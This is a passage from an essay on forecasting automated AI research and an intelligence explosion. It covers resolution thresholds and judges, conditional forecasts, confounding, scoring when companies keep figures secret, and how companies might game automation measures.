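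| Threshold | AI alone does at least as well on half the tasks | 50% over the year | A factor of 27 within the year, while research staff and research compute each grow no more than threefold |
| Judge | METR | An outside auditor with access to the accounts | Epoch AI, using the company's records |

The 50% threshold is roughly the share needed for the loop to sustain itself in Cunningham and colleagues' calculation, at the most favourable value. The factor of 27 is three years of progress at the old rate of about threefold a year. But by the more recent estimate of tenfold a year, a factor of 27 would be only about 1.4 times the old pace, so the question has to specify how progress is measured as well as the number.

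Someone who expects an intelligence explosion before 2029 should answer all three questions with high probabilities. Someone who expects full automation but steeply diminishing returns could give the first two a high probability and the third a low one. Someone who thinks AI will never choose good research directions might give even the first a low probability, if the tasks required such choices.

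Simpler indicators can mislead. Chan, Padarath and colleagues expect human labour to become more valuable before full automation, so companies might hire more researchers until shortly before they need none, and the number of researchers would not fall until late in the process. Compute's share of the research budget can rise even without more automation, because training runs got bigger. Many of the 14 indicators also lag behind events, so there may be little time to act once they look alarming.

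They also warn that progress could rise very unevenly with automation. AI might do 95% of the work while people still set the direction, with little change in the pace of progress. Automating the last 5% could then speed up progress dramatically but would barely move the indicators. One of the three questions is therefore about progress itself.

A forecaster also needs questions that resolve sooner. One could ask every six months whether the share of spending on AI researchers has passed 10%, 20% or 30%. Cunningham and colleagues suggest the easier method of asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If managers said that twice as many researchers would add almost nothing without more compute, that would suggest, years before any deadline, that compute is a bottleneck. Their answers would still be opinions, but a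 company could collect them in a week.

### Conditional forecasts

A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event if another happens. Suppose one person gives full automation by the end of 2028 a 60% chance and, if it happens, gives a threefold acceleration within a year a 30% chance. Another person says 10% and 90%. Ignoring acceleration without full automation, their overall chances of acceleration are 18% and 9%. A survey that asked only about acceleration would make them look fairly similar, although they disagree about both steps.

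An organiser can score a conditional forecast only if the condition comes true. If full automation doesn't arrive by the end of 2028, forecasts of 30% and 90% that are conditional on it both go unscored, even if one was absurd. Nearer milestones are therefore more useful conditions. In its 2025 pilot, METR asked about acceleration if AI beat people at month-long projects, which is more likely to happen by a given date than full automation.

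Conditional forecasts don't show what causes what. Alexander gives the example of a forecast of whether the economy will be worse if the Democrats win an election. It might be, but only because a bad economy helped them win. Forecasts conditional on AI policy have the same problem. Governments are most likely to restrict AI training when progress is alarmingly fast, so a forecaster could correctly expect faster progress in years with restrictions, even if every restriction slowed it down.

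Forecasters can reduce this problem by adding conditions, such as the supply of chips and the previous year's pace, until the restriction is the main difference. Ten yes-or-no conditions have 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a human panel to forecast but not for an AI system. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that AI is now about as good as the best people on ordinary questions. However, about a year before Alexander wrote, the institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions. It now plans to test them on causal questions with Freeciv, a strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens. Alexander adds that AI forecasters, like people, have kept underestimating AI progress, so for now their forecasts on this subject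 are doubtful.

### Secret evidence and gamed measures

Much of the evidence that would settle these questions exists only inside AI companies. Chan, Winter and colleagues note that current reporting laws either don't adequately cover AI used in internal research or don't specify what companies must report. An auditor might never see the research budget, so the organiser has to decide in advance how to handle a question if that happens.

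If the organiser counts a missing answer as "no", secrecy changes the scores. Suppose a company spends over half its research budget on AI researchers but doesn't publish the figure. Someone who gave this an 80% chance gets a Brier score of 0.64 instead of 0.04. Cancelling the question avoids this error but leaves only questions that companies were willing to answer, and they are probably more willing when the answer flatters them.

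A better solution is for an auditor to publish only whether the share passed 50%, which tells competitors much less than the exact figure. Chan, Padarath and colleagues also suggest confidential reports to governments and totals for the whole industry. A total protects individual companies, but it could hide one company that was far ahead of the others. If a company might not disclose the figure, the organiser can ask a separate question about whether it will, so that forecasters don't mix their views on secrecy with their views on AI.

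A company can also influence the measure by training its models for a particular benchmark or moving spending from one category to another. Chan, Padarath and colleagues warn that companies could understate automation for fear of government intervention. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed levels at which its automation measures would trigger limits. If governments or companies set such levels, companies would have a stronger reason to stay just below them, and the figures would become less reliable for forecasting.

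Forecasters can overestimate this effect. Many of the 421 participants thought companies would hesitate to report high scores on the cybersecurity test, which partly explains why they expected 62% when the result was 82%. The judge can make the research tasks in the first of the three questions harder to game by writing new ones after each model's release and keeping them private.

A question can also become unanswerable when a company changes its own rules. The 421 forecasters had to predict whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion, but the company dropped that category in April 2025. An answer can change even after it has been settled. Epoch AI raised the final score on a test of computer use from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its review, so a question needs a date after which the judge's answer is final.
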